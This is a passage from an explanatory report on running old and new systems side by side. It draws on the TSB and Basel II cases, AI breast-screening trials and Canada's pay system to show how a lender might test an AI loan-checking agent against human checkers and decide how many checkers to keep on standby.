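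Transfers cause trouble even when each account is on only one core. When a customer moves $200 from savings on the new core to a current account on the old one, the new core must subtract the money and the old core must add it. If the second step fails, the $200 is missing from both accounts. Banks pass such transfers through a suspense account, a temporary holding account that should return to zero. If $200 is still there at the end of the day, staff know a transfer is incomplete.

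All this work makes a failure smaller and easier to reverse. If savings accounts fail on the new core, current accounts are unaffected, and the bank has to return only savings accounts to the old core. As with payroll, the return is quick only if the old core has kept receiving transactions.

### TSB's migration in April 2018

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) describes how TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved almost everything to a new platform in a single weekend, 20 to 22 April 2018. TSB had been using the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds Banking Group. Sabadell, the Spanish bank that bought TSB in 2015, planned to move it to a British version of Sabadell's own platform. TSB moved a few functions before that weekend, including its mobile app and cash machines.

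TSB chose a single move partly because a staged one, between platforms run by two different companies, would have been difficult and expensive. It also believed that Lloyds was resistant to a staged move. TSB thought a single move would disturb customers least, since moving one product at a time would have stopped them from seeing all their accounts together. A bank that controls both cores can avoid this problem by building an app that reads from each, but TSB did not control the old core.

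The single move also made a return to Lloyds' platform "essentially impossible", according to the authority. TSB had to give Lloyds formal notice that it was leaving, after which it could not use the platform long term, and the platform would be disabled very soon after the data had moved. TSB's directors had seen this danger by December 2015, when board minutes recorded that the bank must not end up without any IT infrastructure.

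Testing was therefore the main safeguard. The new platform used two data centers that served customers at the same time, so that one could keep running if the other failed. TSB had planned to test both together under realistic volumes. In the weeks before the move, it accepted a proposal to test only one from SABIS, the Sabadell subsidiary building the platform. TSB's technology staff decided this informally and did not document it or report it to senior management, because they did not see it as a risk. The last tests ended on 17 April, the day before the board met to approve the final steps.

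The data arrived correctly, but many customers could not reach their accounts. Online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and the problems affected all 550 branches. Worried customers then overloaded some of the bank's contact channels. Some of the digital problems eased within three days, but more limited ones lasted for months. The Prudential Regulation Authority traced the direct causes largely to faults in configuration, capacity and code. These included errors in how the two data centers were set up to work together, which cut off customers using the app and the website. The regulator fined TSB £18.9 million for failures in managing the project and its suppliers, reduced from £27 million because TSB agreed to settle early.

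A parallel run that compared outputs would have missed much of this. If TSB had calculated every balance on both platforms each night for three months, the balances would probably have matched, and the bank might have cut over with too much confidence. The comparison might have exposed some of the coding faults, but it would not have tested how the new platform handled a great many people logging in on a Monday morning.

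Other kinds of side-by-side running would have caught more. TSB could have sent a copy of real traffic, such as balance enquiries, to both new data centers and discarded the answers. This would have had a good chance of revealing the configuration errors, but so would the much cheaper test that TSB had planned and dropped. Moving customers in batches would have locked out thousands of people at first instead of a large part of the customer base. A small batch puts little load on a platform, so the capacity shortage might have appeared only in a later batch, but TSB could have stopped there because the old platform would still have been running.

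TSB had some warning, because several of the functions it moved early had outages or slow repairs, but managers treated these as expected problems in a platform that would mature. The bank also had not rehearsed a large failure with SABIS and its suppliers, so their procedures for handling one proved weak when they were needed. A parallel run would not have tested those procedures either, because the old system keeps serving customers throughout and nobody has to handle an emergency.

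### Basel II and the parallel runs that went on for years

American banks have also used the term "parallel run" for a test of calculations rather than customer accounts. Basel II is an international agreement on how much capital banks must have, meaning money of their own that can absorb losses. The American version, in force from April 2008, required the largest banks to calculate that amount with their own risk models. Before a bank could use its model to set its required capital, it had to run the model alongside the existing rules.

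The *Interagency Statement* (2008), issued by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the other federal bank regulators, sets out the procedure for a parallel run. The old rules remained the system of record and determined how much capital the bank needed. Each quarter, the bank confidentially reported its results under the new rules to its supervisor. The run had to include at least four consecutive quarters in which the bank met all the requirements to the supervisor's satisfaction. A bank needed only a board-approved plan to start, but the supervisor decided when the run could end and could extend it for as long as the bank fell short. The four-quarter minimum was still in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, in June 2026.

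The regulators also planned a gradual cutover. Capital requirements depend on risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. Suppose a bank had $100 billion of risk-weighted assets under the old rules and $80 billion under its own model. In the first stage after the parallel run, the bank would have had to use a figure of at least $95 billion, then $90 billion in the second and $85 billion in the third, with each stage lasting at least a year. These minimums would have limited the damage from an overly optimistic model while everyone gained experience with it.

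The largest banks had to plan to enter the first of these stages by April 2011, although supervisors could extend the date. The runs lasted much longer. In a conference speech reported in Central Banking's *US banks and regulators both failed on Basel II parallel runs*, Evan Sekeris of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond said that no American institution had left its parallel run and that this reflected badly on both banks and regulators. The first eight groups finished in February 2014 (Federal Reserve, *Agencies permit certain banking organizations to begin using advanced approaches framework*, 2014) and began to use their models that April. State Street's *Form 10-K* for 2010 shows that the custody bank, one of the eight, was already in the qualification period when it filed, so its run took about three years or more. Bank of America did not finish until September 2015 (Federal Reserve,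 2015). Three foreign-owned groups, including HSBC's North American business, got permission not to use the models at all (Federal Reserve, *Advanced Approaches Capital Framework Implementation*).

Some of the delay came from ordinary project problems and some from changing rules. *Dodd-Frank slows down full implementation of Basel II*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, mentions known difficulties with data and risk-management systems. It also quotes a Deloitte consultant who said that parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law passed after the 2008 crisis, conflicted with the Basel II rules. The banks and their supervisors had begun the parallel run before its scope could be fixed.

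Another difficulty was that nobody had a correct answer to compare the models with. *Still no end in sight for US banks' parallel run*, also on Risk.net, describes approval for operational risk, the risk of losses from causes such as fraud, failed systems and lawsuits, as being in limbo. According to bankregblog's *Operational Risk Capital*, each bank had to estimate the yearly loss it would exceed only once in a thousand years. Four or even forty quarters of actual losses can't show whether such an estimate is right. The Basel Committee, the international body behind the agreement, had expected banks' methods to converge on a best practice. By 2016 it had concluded that they had not, and it later abandoned this type of model.

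The old rules could not serve as the standard either, because the new ones were meant to give different results. At the end of 2013, State Street had $80.1 billion of risk-weighted assets under the old rules and an estimated $104.9 billion under the new models, a difference of 31 percent. In payroll, a difference that large would suggest a mistake. Here most of it came from the change in the rules, so a supervisor had to judge the bank's methods, data and controls instead of matching two numbers. That takes longer and leaves more room for disagreement. Bank of America's *10-Q*, a quarterly report filed before its parallel run ended, warned investors that regulators might reject its models or approve them only with significant modifications. When the approval came, Bank of America (2015) referred investors to a capital estimate that reflected certain modifications.

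One benefit of the long parallel run was that regulators reviewing the banks' work found technical errors and unclear requirements in the rule itself. They corrected these in *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2015), published in the Federal Register. Parallel runs can therefore help people find mistakes in the instructions, even when both systems follow them.

The banks had to keep doing both calculations after the parallel run ended. Under a provision of the Dodd-Frank Act, regulators required a bank with an approved model to keep meeting the general capital rules too. Bank of America told investors that it would report both results and that the one showing less capital relative to risk would count.

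## Running people and AI side by side before handing over

The lender can test its agent in much the same way that a company tests replacement payroll software, but the results are harder to interpret with an AI system.

Unlike payroll software, an AI agent may give different answers to the same input, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. It may pass a loan file in the morning and send the same file back in the afternoon. Comparing the agent's decision with a person's once per file can't reveal this. The lender could give the agent 200 files five times each and count how many get mixed results. This test measures only consistency, since the agent can make the same mistake all five times.

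Many tasks also have no single right answer. Two experienced checkers may disagree about whether overtime counts as regular income, and both may have good reasons. The lender should find out how often its checkers disagree with each other. If two of them disagree on 3 percent of files, an agent that disagrees with them on 3 percent may be no worse than a colleague.

The people are sometimes wrong too. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's AI on old mammograms (breast X-rays) from 115,973 British women and checked the results against 39 months of later records. The AI flagged 54 percent of the cancers doctors had found by the end of that period, while the first human reader had flagged 44 percent. If the researchers had treated the human reading as the right answer, they would have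 counted every cancer the reader missed and the AI caught as a false alarm.

Finally, the supplier may replace the model after the test, and results for the old version may not hold for the new one.

### Shadow mode or live use

A parallel run with AI usually starts in shadow mode. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes such a run in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Clinicians never saw the AI's output, which made the test easier for the hospital's managers to approve.

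Shadow mode also shows how well the AI works on current cases, which may differ from those its developers used. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's AI silently at 12 London screening sites in the winter of 2023–24. They had used images from 2016 to set its threshold, the score above which it recommends recalling a woman for more tests. In about the first two weeks, the AI would have recalled 11.3 percent of women at one screening service and 12.3 percent at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8 and 5.3 percent. Because the AI was running silently, the bad setting caused no unnecessary tests. The researchers changed the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7 and 10 percent. They attribute the problem partly to newer X-ray machines and changes in how people read the images.

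*The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on AI agents in smaller companies, recommends using shadow mode in office work to find missing data, needless referrals to staff and "hidden employee correction work". Queensland Health's payroll clerks did a great deal of this correction work before the attempt to replace their system.

But shadow mode can't show how people respond to the AI. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using mammograms from two NHS centers where two people normally read each image. AI replaced the second reader, and 22 professionals settled the cases that needed a further decision, a step called arbitration. Before arbitration, the human reader or the AI had flagged 32 percent of the interval cancers, those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening.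 After arbitration, only 9 percent were still marked for recall, compared with 6 percent when both readers were human. A shadow run would have recorded the AI's flags but not people's decisions to dismiss most of them.

An agent that acts on its own also needs some live testing. If the lender's agent tries to email a customer to ask for a missing payslip, shadow mode blocks the email, so no reply arrives. Staff can give the agent the reply a checker received, but this doesn't test whether customers would understand the agent's own email.

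The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends moving from shadow mode to a small share of real cases, and to full use only after engineers have tested monitoring and rollback. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording joint work by people and agents, includes an intermediate "trial" mode in which people review every result the agent delivers. Another cautious option is to let the AI add checks but not remove any. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a live study called GEMINI, the AI sent 1,345 additional cases to human readers, who recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers. The lender could similarly have a person recheck any file the agent objects to. That would show whether the agent's objections are useful, but not whether its approvals are safe.

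### All cases or a sample

While the fifty checkers still check every file, the agent can shadow them on all 2,000 at little extra cost. The main expense is investigating the differences. Once the agent's decisions count, each file that a person also checks takes another 12 minutes of staff time that the lender would otherwise save. Having people check a random 5 percent, or 100 files a day, would occupy two and a half checkers.

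A computer should choose the sample. If a supervisor picks the files, or checkers duplicate whatever they have time for, the sample will probably contain too many easy ones. The lender should also spread the sample over several weeks. Duplicating every file would produce 3,000 comparisons in a day and a half, but that period might not include the month-end rush or any applications from seasonal workers.

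### Keeping people blind to the AI's answer

If a checker sees the agent's decision first, the comparison no longer measures two independent judgments. If the agent is wrong on 40 of 2,000 files, checkers who work alone might disagree with it on 36 of them, an apparent error rate of 1.8 percent. If they see the agent's answers first and accept half of the wrong ones, they will disagree on only 20, and the apparent error rate will fall to 1 percent although the agent's work is no better. Bara warns that polished AI output tends to get less scrutiny than it needs.

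People can also judge an AI's work more harshly than a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists mammograms from 220 women, already marked by either a person or an AI, and randomly chose whether to disclose which. The radiologists were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as one from a person. They also corrected the first reader's mistakes more often when they knew whether a person or an AI had made them, in 19.1 percent of cases rather than 13.6 percent. The extra scrutiny was useful, but it means that an unblinded comparison partly measures what people think of AI.

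The lender can avoid this by recording the checker's decision before revealing the agent's. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a similar approach in the ScreenTrustCAD trial. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and cases with a high AI score then went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them.

Whoever settles the disagreements should not know which answer came from the agent either. The source is hard to hide in written work. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, three experts rated AI answers to medical questions, some of which an AI had written with access to clinical guidelines. The researchers removed the citations from those answers to disguise them, but the experts still identified them with 98.5 percent accuracy. *The Alberta Quality Assessment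 Tool*, a checklist for studies of medical AI, advises researchers to check whether the blinding worked, for instance by asking evaluators to guess which answers came from AI. The lender can hide the source more easily by reducing both results to the same short form: pass or send back, the monthly income, and one reason from a fixed list.

### Who settles disagreements

The adjudicator should know the work well and have no stake in the result. For the lender, this could be a senior checker from another team, but not the manager of the agent project or a checker whose job depends on the outcome. The adjudicator looks at the original documents and decides whether the agent is wrong, the checker is wrong, both are wrong, both decisions are acceptable, or the lending policy is unclear. In hard cases, two adjudicators can decide separately and then discuss their answers. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate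 LLM Performance?* (2026) used this method when two AI models and the existing human labels did not all agree.

Having a person judge the cases where two systems disagree can reverse the result of a test. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) describes a home-care service that tested a small AI model as a replacement for a larger one. The models helped decide which caregivers to contact about available work, and they disagreed on 77 of 880 cases. The developers asked a professional scheduler, who did not know which model had made which decision, to judge these cases rather than counting them all as errors by the new model. The scheduler sided with the new model 48 times and the old one 29 times. This was one person's judgment, but it was better evidence than the old model's own answers.

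Adjudicators make mistakes too. In the study by Warren and colleagues, they overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. These mistakes were partly excusable, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location. The adjudicators also correctly overruled the AI on 2,307 women without cancer. The researchers could tell which decisions were wrong only from later medical records. The lender will also learn more about some disputed files a year later, when it knows which customers repaid their loans.

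The lender also needs to allow time for this work. At the NHS center that sent only disagreements to arbitration, replacing a human reader with AI increased arbitrations by 142 percent.

### Errors that both sides share

A comparison can reveal an error only if the two sides disagree. If the checker and the agent both accept a forged payslip, the file is recorded as a match. Shared mistakes like this are especially likely if developers built the agent from the checkers' past decisions, or if both follow the same outdated manual.

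The mammogram records give an idea of how many cases both people and AI can miss. In the data that Kelly and colleagues used, human screening had missed all 336 interval cancers, and the AI flagged only 25 percent of them. Human readers and the AI had therefore both cleared about 250 women who later turned out to have cancer. Comparing the readings could not have revealed any of these cancers, though some were probably not yet visible.

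The adjudicator also has to review some of the cases where both sides agree, to look for shared errors. The home-care developers included 115 cases on which the old and new models agreed. Judged against the old model, the new one seemed to have no particular problem with wrongful approvals. Judged by the scheduler, wrongful approvals were 27 percent for the new model and 20 percent for the old. For a sample of the loan files on which both sides agree, the lender could phone the employer to confirm the customer's income instead of relying only on the documents.

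### How long the run should last

The number of cases needed depends on how rare the errors must be. If the agent's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it makes no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, so that is the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate when no errors are found. For example, if the lender finds no errors in 3,000 files, it can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

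The table shows how long this takes at 100 files a day. A single error lengthens the run by more than half.

| Error rate to support | Files needed with no errors | Working days | Files needed with one error | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 | about 475 | 5 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 | about 4,750 | 48 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 | about 47,500 | 475 |

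The agent and the checkers will probably disagree on some of the 3,000 files. If they disagree on 2 percent, the adjudicator has 60 files to settle, or two a day. Suppose the adjudicator finds that the checker was wrong in 35 of these, the agent was wrong in 20, and both decisions were acceptable in 5. Twenty errors in 3,000 files put the upper bound on the agent's error rate at just under 1 percent, so the lender can't claim a rate below 1 in 1,000. It can say that the agent made fewer of the errors found than the checkers did.

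These figures rest on assumptions that can easily fail, including that the cases are independent. For example, 200 files from one employer may all use a payslip layout that the agent misreads. Technical faults can also affect many answers at once. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026), which describes a small test of repeated AI calls, warns that the calls may share a temporary fault or stored data at the provider.

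The sample must also resemble future work, and the comparison must catch every error. Catching every error is the hardest condition to meet because the person and the AI can make the same error, which the comparison won't detect. If the adjudicator thoroughly reviews 300 of the agreed files and finds no errors, the lender can conclude only that fewer than 1 in 100 agreed files contain a shared error. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the adjudicator would have to thoroughly review 3,000 agreed files and find no errors.

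The agent must also stay the same while the lender counts. Developers can spend weeks adjusting its instructions, but they must then test the final version on files they have not used before. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes a similar step in its method for approving agents for company work. Developers choose the cheapest rule for involving people that meets the company's reliability requirements, then freeze the rule and test it on new cases. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) gives a similar mathematical guarantee. An organization can use a limited number of expert evaluations to choose a rule for when the AI should hand a case to a person, and know how likely the rule is to meet its quality standard, but it must then keep the rule fixed.

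Random samples are a poor way to study rare, costly errors. If one file in 2,000 contains a forged payslip, 3,000 random files will contain 1.5 on average, with a 22 percent chance of containing none. The lender could instead mix 300 forgeries from past investigations into the agent's work. If the agent catches them all, its miss rate for forgeries of that kind is probably below 1 percent. The lender should report this result separately from the random sample's, because the added forgeries make the mix of files artificial. Kelly and colleagues faced the same difficulty with small groups of women, and estimated that they would need 10,000 to 15,000 examinations per group to measure the AI's detection rate to within 5 percentage points.

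### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on reducing a duplicate human check comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Two radiologists normally read each Swedish mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with AI or with the usual two readers. The AI group had 53,043 women and the other had 52,872 (ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*).

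In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with low and intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. This reduced the number of readings by 44.2 percent compared with having two radiologists read every mammogram, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without.

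The main measure was interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, over two years, because the number of cancers found at screening does not show how many the radiologists missed. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as 12 percent fewer, but the difference could easily be chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The researchers had decided beforehand that up to 20 percent more would be acceptable, so the trial showed that the new method was not unacceptably worse. The evidence is firmer that screening with AI caught a larger share of the cancers, 80.5 percent compared with 73.8 percent. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women.

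This design avoids several problems with case-by-case comparison. Nobody had to decide whether the AI or the radiologist was right about a particular image, and a cancer that both missed could still be found during the follow-up. However, it took a long time and required many women.

The trial supports removing the second reader from mammograms with low and intermediate scores, when the remaining radiologist has the AI's help. At least one person read every mammogram, so the trial did not test removing both radiologists. It also does not show how much of the benefit came from the risk scores and how much from the marks on the images. Sánchez notes that the researchers did not study overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. A breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026)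 adds that the trial covered one country, one AI system, one type of X-ray machine and fairly experienced radiologists.

The trial also did not test a return to the old method. A clinic that cut its reading staff to match the new workload would have capacity for 110 readings per 100 women. If it then had to suspend the AI, it could give two readings to only 55 of every 100 women, or one reading to everyone.

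### When to finish and when to start again

*CHAP* lists evidence to collect before giving an agent more freedom, including how often people agree with it or override it, how often it declines to decide, and whether its performance is stable across teams and conditions. The proposal leaves the thresholds to each organization. The lender might end its parallel run when all of these conditions hold:

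- In 3,000 random files, the agent made no more than 20 errors, and none of them was serious, such as passing a file without proof of income.
- It caught all 300 forged payslips.
- A thorough review of 300 agreed files found no serious error.
- Fewer than 1 percent of the repeated files got mixed results.
- It referred no more than 5 percent of files to people. Without this limit, an agent could reach a low error rate by passing on everything difficult.
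- The results were acceptable for each type of loan, and the sample included at least one month-end.
- Staff have tested returning the work to the checkers.

The lender should also write down in advance what would restart the side-by-side run. The clearest case is a new model version, even if the supplier describes it as an improvement. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared an older and a newer version of Transpara, the software used in MASAI, on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The newer version was better overall, giving the highest risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1 percent for the older one. But while 58 of these cancers gained the highest score, 11 lost it. Under the MASAI rule, one radiologist instead of two would have read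 those 11 women's examinations.

The lender doesn't have to repeat everything after every change. It can keep the 3,000 files with their settled answers and run a new version of the agent on them in 12 hours. This shows which decisions have changed, but the stored files contain no new kinds of case, and the test becomes less informative if developers keep adjusting the agent to pass it.

| What changed | What the lender repeats |
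|---|---|
| The model version, the agent's instructions or a tool it uses | Run the stored files again, then take a new blind random sample |
| The kind of case, such as a new payslip layout or loan type | Have people check all such files until there are enough to judge the agent on them |
| A lending rule | Correct the stored answers, then retest the files the rule affects |

Restarting the test also gives the agent more chances to pass by luck. An agent with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5 percent chance of passing the 3,000-file test. If the lender restarts the test after each failure and the repairs make no difference, the agent has about a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The lender should therefore record every attempt and be suspicious of a pass that follows many failures.

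Frequent model changes also limit how low an error rate the lender can establish. If the supplier replaces the model every six months, or about 125 working days, a 300-day run can never finish on one version. At 100 files a day, the lender could compare at most 12,500 files before the next version arrived, enough to support an error rate below about 1 in 4,000. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000 before the model changed, it would have to duplicate 240 files a day, and the result would come just as the supplier withdrew the model.

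## What the human process costs and how much of it to keep

Suppose the lender's agent has passed its parallel run. The lender still employs the fifty checkers, and the finance director wants to know how many it will keep. Their salaries are easy to look up, but the other costs of a human process are spread across several budgets, so an organization can run one for years without knowing its total cost.

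### What the bill includes

Fifty checkers cost $4 million a year in pay. A ten-person team would cost less, but if a fifth of its members leave each year, the lender has to recruit and train two replacements for work it hopes it won't need.

Double entry is expensive during a parallel run. If each checker spends two extra minutes per file typing the result into a second system, 2,000 files a day take 67 extra hours, which is the work of more than eight people, or about $670,000 a year. Reconciliation adds to this. If the two sides disagree on 2 percent of files and an adjudicator needs half an hour for each, the 40 disagreements a day take two and a half people, or $200,000 a year. Most of this spending ends when the parallel run ends.

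The cost of old software falls more slowly than the number of users. A supplier may charge for each account, but someone has to maintain the server, install security updates and keep the connections to other systems working, whether ten people use the software or fifty.

Every change to the work also has to be made twice. When the lending policy changes, one person rewrites the agent's instructions and tests them, and another updates the manual and briefs the checkers. Twenty-four one-hour briefings a year for ten checkers cost only about $10,000 in pay, but the delay can cost more. If the agent could apply a new rule tomorrow but the next briefing is two weeks away, the lender must either wait or let the agent and the checkers follow different rules. Letting the rules differ does no harm until the agent stops and the checkers take over using the old policy.

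Finally, an organization that has people do live work for practice gives up the AI system's advantages in speed, volume and cost, as Gan and Gan (2026) note in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. Quality may suffer too. In the hypothetical parallel run described earlier, the checkers were wrong on 35 of 3,000 files and the agent on 20. At those rates, checking 400 files by hand each day would lead to about two more errors a day than using the agent, or about 500 more a year.

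### Canada's two federal pay systems

The Canadian government ran into problems in 2016 because it cut pay staff while changing its pay system. It is now trying to limit the cost of running two systems at once.

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) describes both episodes. In 2016 the government replaced a 40-year-old pay system with one called Phoenix. At the same time it moved the pay work of 46 departments and agencies to a single center in Miramichi, New Brunswick. It eliminated about 1,200 positions for pay advisers, who process pay and correct errors, and created 550 positions at the center, 460 of them for advisers. Employees immediately began to receive too much pay, too little or none. Phoenix needed manual workarounds to handle some types of pay, so the government had removed advisers when it needed them.

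Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department that runs federal pay, later hired and trained more advisers. Its deputy minister told members of parliament in May 2026 that the failure came from underestimating how hard it would be to make both changes at once, according to the department's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026). The pay center still does most of this work by hand. In the month to 25 March 2026 it processed 104,000 transactions, 79,000 of them manually. Another 206,000 were waiting, 92,000 of them more than a year old.

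The government is replacing Phoenix and more than 30 separate personnel systems with Dayforce, a commercial product. Phoenix remains the system of record while officials test Dayforce with a parallel run, which compares gross and net pay in both systems for the same employees and pay periods. According to the quarterly report in the Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025), the first cycle of tests began on 21 November 2025, and a second, with more employees, is scheduled for 20 April to 30 June 2026.

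The same report itemizes what the government spent in the 2025–26 financial year. Running the existing pay operation cost C$785.6 million, including C$318.4 million for the pay center and its advisers and C$252.5 million for software and IT support. Testing the new system, which paid no employees that year, cost another C$255.4 million, or about a third more. Most of the C$785.6 million is not a cost of running two systems, because the government would have to pay its employees anyway, and some of it goes toward clearing old cases.

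After the tests, the government will run both systems for a second, longer period. About 100 departments and agencies will move to Dayforce in waves, and Phoenix will keep paying those that have not yet moved. The duplicate spending gives the government time to learn from each wave. It may also allow a return to Phoenix, since the government is keeping its data there until the move is complete. Because the change is phased, most of this spending will not provide a second check on anyone's pay.

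In January 2026 the department shortened this period by about three years, so the last departments are now due to move by 31 March 2031 instead of in 2034. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada reports that the department did this to limit the complexity and cost of running two pay systems for so long. If the yearly C$252.5 million for software and IT stayed level until the last department left Phoenix, finishing three years earlier would save up to C$760 million on that item. The real saving is probably smaller, because the amount also covers work on personnel systems. Finishing earlier also leaves more time before the supplier could stop supporting Phoenix, which could happen as early as 2036. The old schedule left only about two years.

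The Auditor General warned that the shortcut has its own risks. The department may have less time to test and stabilize Dayforce, and to correct problems between waves. It may also fail to clear the backlog before the move, which would carry existing errors into the new system. Other departments may have less time to prepare their data, learn the new processes and train their staff. The auditors cautioned that if officials do not manage these risks, employees could face pay problems like those that followed Phoenix. Still, they concluded that, overall, officials were managing the project in a way that could deliver accurate pay and value for money.

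The order of events is harder to defend, because officials cut the schedule before they had finished their detailed cost estimates, which were due by December 2026. The preliminary estimate of C$4.2 billion left out departments' costs of making the move. The department does not expect a comparison of the two systems' processing costs until spring 2028. It therefore knew that running two systems was expensive, but could not yet weigh the saving against the added risk.

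The pilot was not yet live at the latest official update. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay*, a set of answers to employees' questions revised in August 2026, says that officials were finishing the design and build and had been testing with real employee data since June. They aim to move three organizations, with about 30,000 employees in total, to the new system in 2027: the department itself, Shared Services Canada and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission. In June 2025, a feasibility study summarized in the Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* rated the results on four of its five criteria as good or adequate, and the result on the fifth, whether the government could operate the new system, as insufficient.

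The government is also testing a partial reversal of the 2016 centralization. Since January 2026, a pilot has placed pay advisers back inside two departments, according to an official at a session recorded in Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2026).

### How many checkers the lender needs

The lender can compare four sizes of team by what each could do during a suspension of five working days.

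| Checkers kept | Yearly pay | Files checked a day | Urgent files unchecked each day | Other files waiting after five days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $4.0 million | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | $0.8 million | 400 | 0 | 8,000 |
| 8 | $0.64 million | 320 | 0 | 8,400 |
| None | $0 | 0 | 300 | 8,500 |

In theory, eight checkers are enough to handle the 300 urgent files at 40 files each. The other 42 would spend the suspension on files that could be left until the agent is back in service, and keeping them would cost $3.36 million a year.

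The size of the team depends on how many files are urgent, so total volume matters only if it brings more urgent files. If 5 percent of the 2,000 files were urgent, three checkers could handle them. At 30 percent the lender would need 15, and at 50 percent it would need 25. The lender should therefore look closely at who decides which files are urgent. If sales staff can mark a file as urgent to please a customer, the urgent share will gradually rise, and the lender will seem to need more checkers.

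If a team has exactly eight checkers and each is away on one day in ten, all eight are at work on only 43 percent of days. On the other days the team falls short of 300 files. With ten on the team, at least eight are present on 93 percent of days. The two extra people cost $160,000 a year and serve as cover for holidays and illness. If the checkers had slowed from 12 minutes per file to 18, the lender would need 12 people for the urgent files alone.

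The small team is also enough for only ten working days. After that, the oldest of the waiting files fall due, and another 1,700 follow every day. Ten checkers could handle about 100 of these on top of the urgent ones. The lender therefore has two weeks to repair the agent, find another method or call former checkers back from other jobs. A list of those people, with a promise from their managers to release them, would cost far less than keeping all fifty in place.

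### When the team is worth its cost

A simple rule compares the cost of the team with the losses it would prevent. The lender should keep the capacity if

expected days lost per year × loss per day × share of the loss averted > yearly cost of the capacity.

Suppose the lender expects the agent to be down for 5 days a year, and a team of ten would prevent 60 percent of the resulting losses. The team costs $800,000 a year, so it pays for itself if an outage without the team would lose the lender more than $800,000 ÷ (5 × 0.6), or about $267,000, a day. The next table shows how this threshold changes with the number of outage days and the share of losses prevented.

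| Expected days lost per year | 30 percent averted | 60 percent averted | 90 percent averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,667,000 | $1,333,000 | $889,000 |
| 2 | $1,333,000 | $667,000 | $444,000 |
| 5 | $533,000 | $267,000 | $178,000 |
| 10 | $267,000 | $133,000 | $89,000 |
| 20 | $133,000 | $67,000 | $44,000 |

The number of days is an average over many years, so one 20-day suspension every four years counts as 5 days a year. The lender should count only days on which people would take over, which excludes short outages and weeks when the agent makes mistakes that nobody has noticed.

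A loss of $267,000 a day, spread over 300 urgent files, is $889 per file. If a late file usually loses the lender a loan worth $2,000 in profit, the daily loss is $600,000 and the team is well worth its cost. If most customers would accept a day's delay and an apology worth $100, the loss is $30,000 and the team costs far more than it saves. The lender should measure the loss against the next best arrangement, such as a rules engine that settles the simple files, rather than against doing nothing.

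Ten checkers handle only a fifth of the files, but they can prevent much more than a fifth of the loss if the files they check cause most of it. If urgent files account for 75 percent of the loss and the team prevents 80 percent of that, it prevents 60 percent of the total.

The cost of the team may be the easiest input to change. If the ten checkers spend four days a week on other work that is worth their pay, the standby capacity costs the lender only the fifth day, or $160,000 a year, and the threshold drops to about $53,000 a day. Some of that other work could be the blind checks that the lender may want anyway to catch silent degradation. All of it has to be work that can wait, because it would stop during a suspension.

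The lender should apply the rule to each addition to the team separately. Ten checkers avert 60 percent of the loss. The other forty add $3.2 million in cost and avert the remaining 40 percent, so they are worth keeping only if the loss exceeds $1.6 million a day. If the lender applied the rule to the whole team at once, it would keep all fifty, at a cost of $4 million, for any loss above $800,000 a day. At a loss of $1 million a day, keeping all fifty leaves the lender $1 million a year better off than keeping none, while keeping ten leaves it $2.2 million better off.

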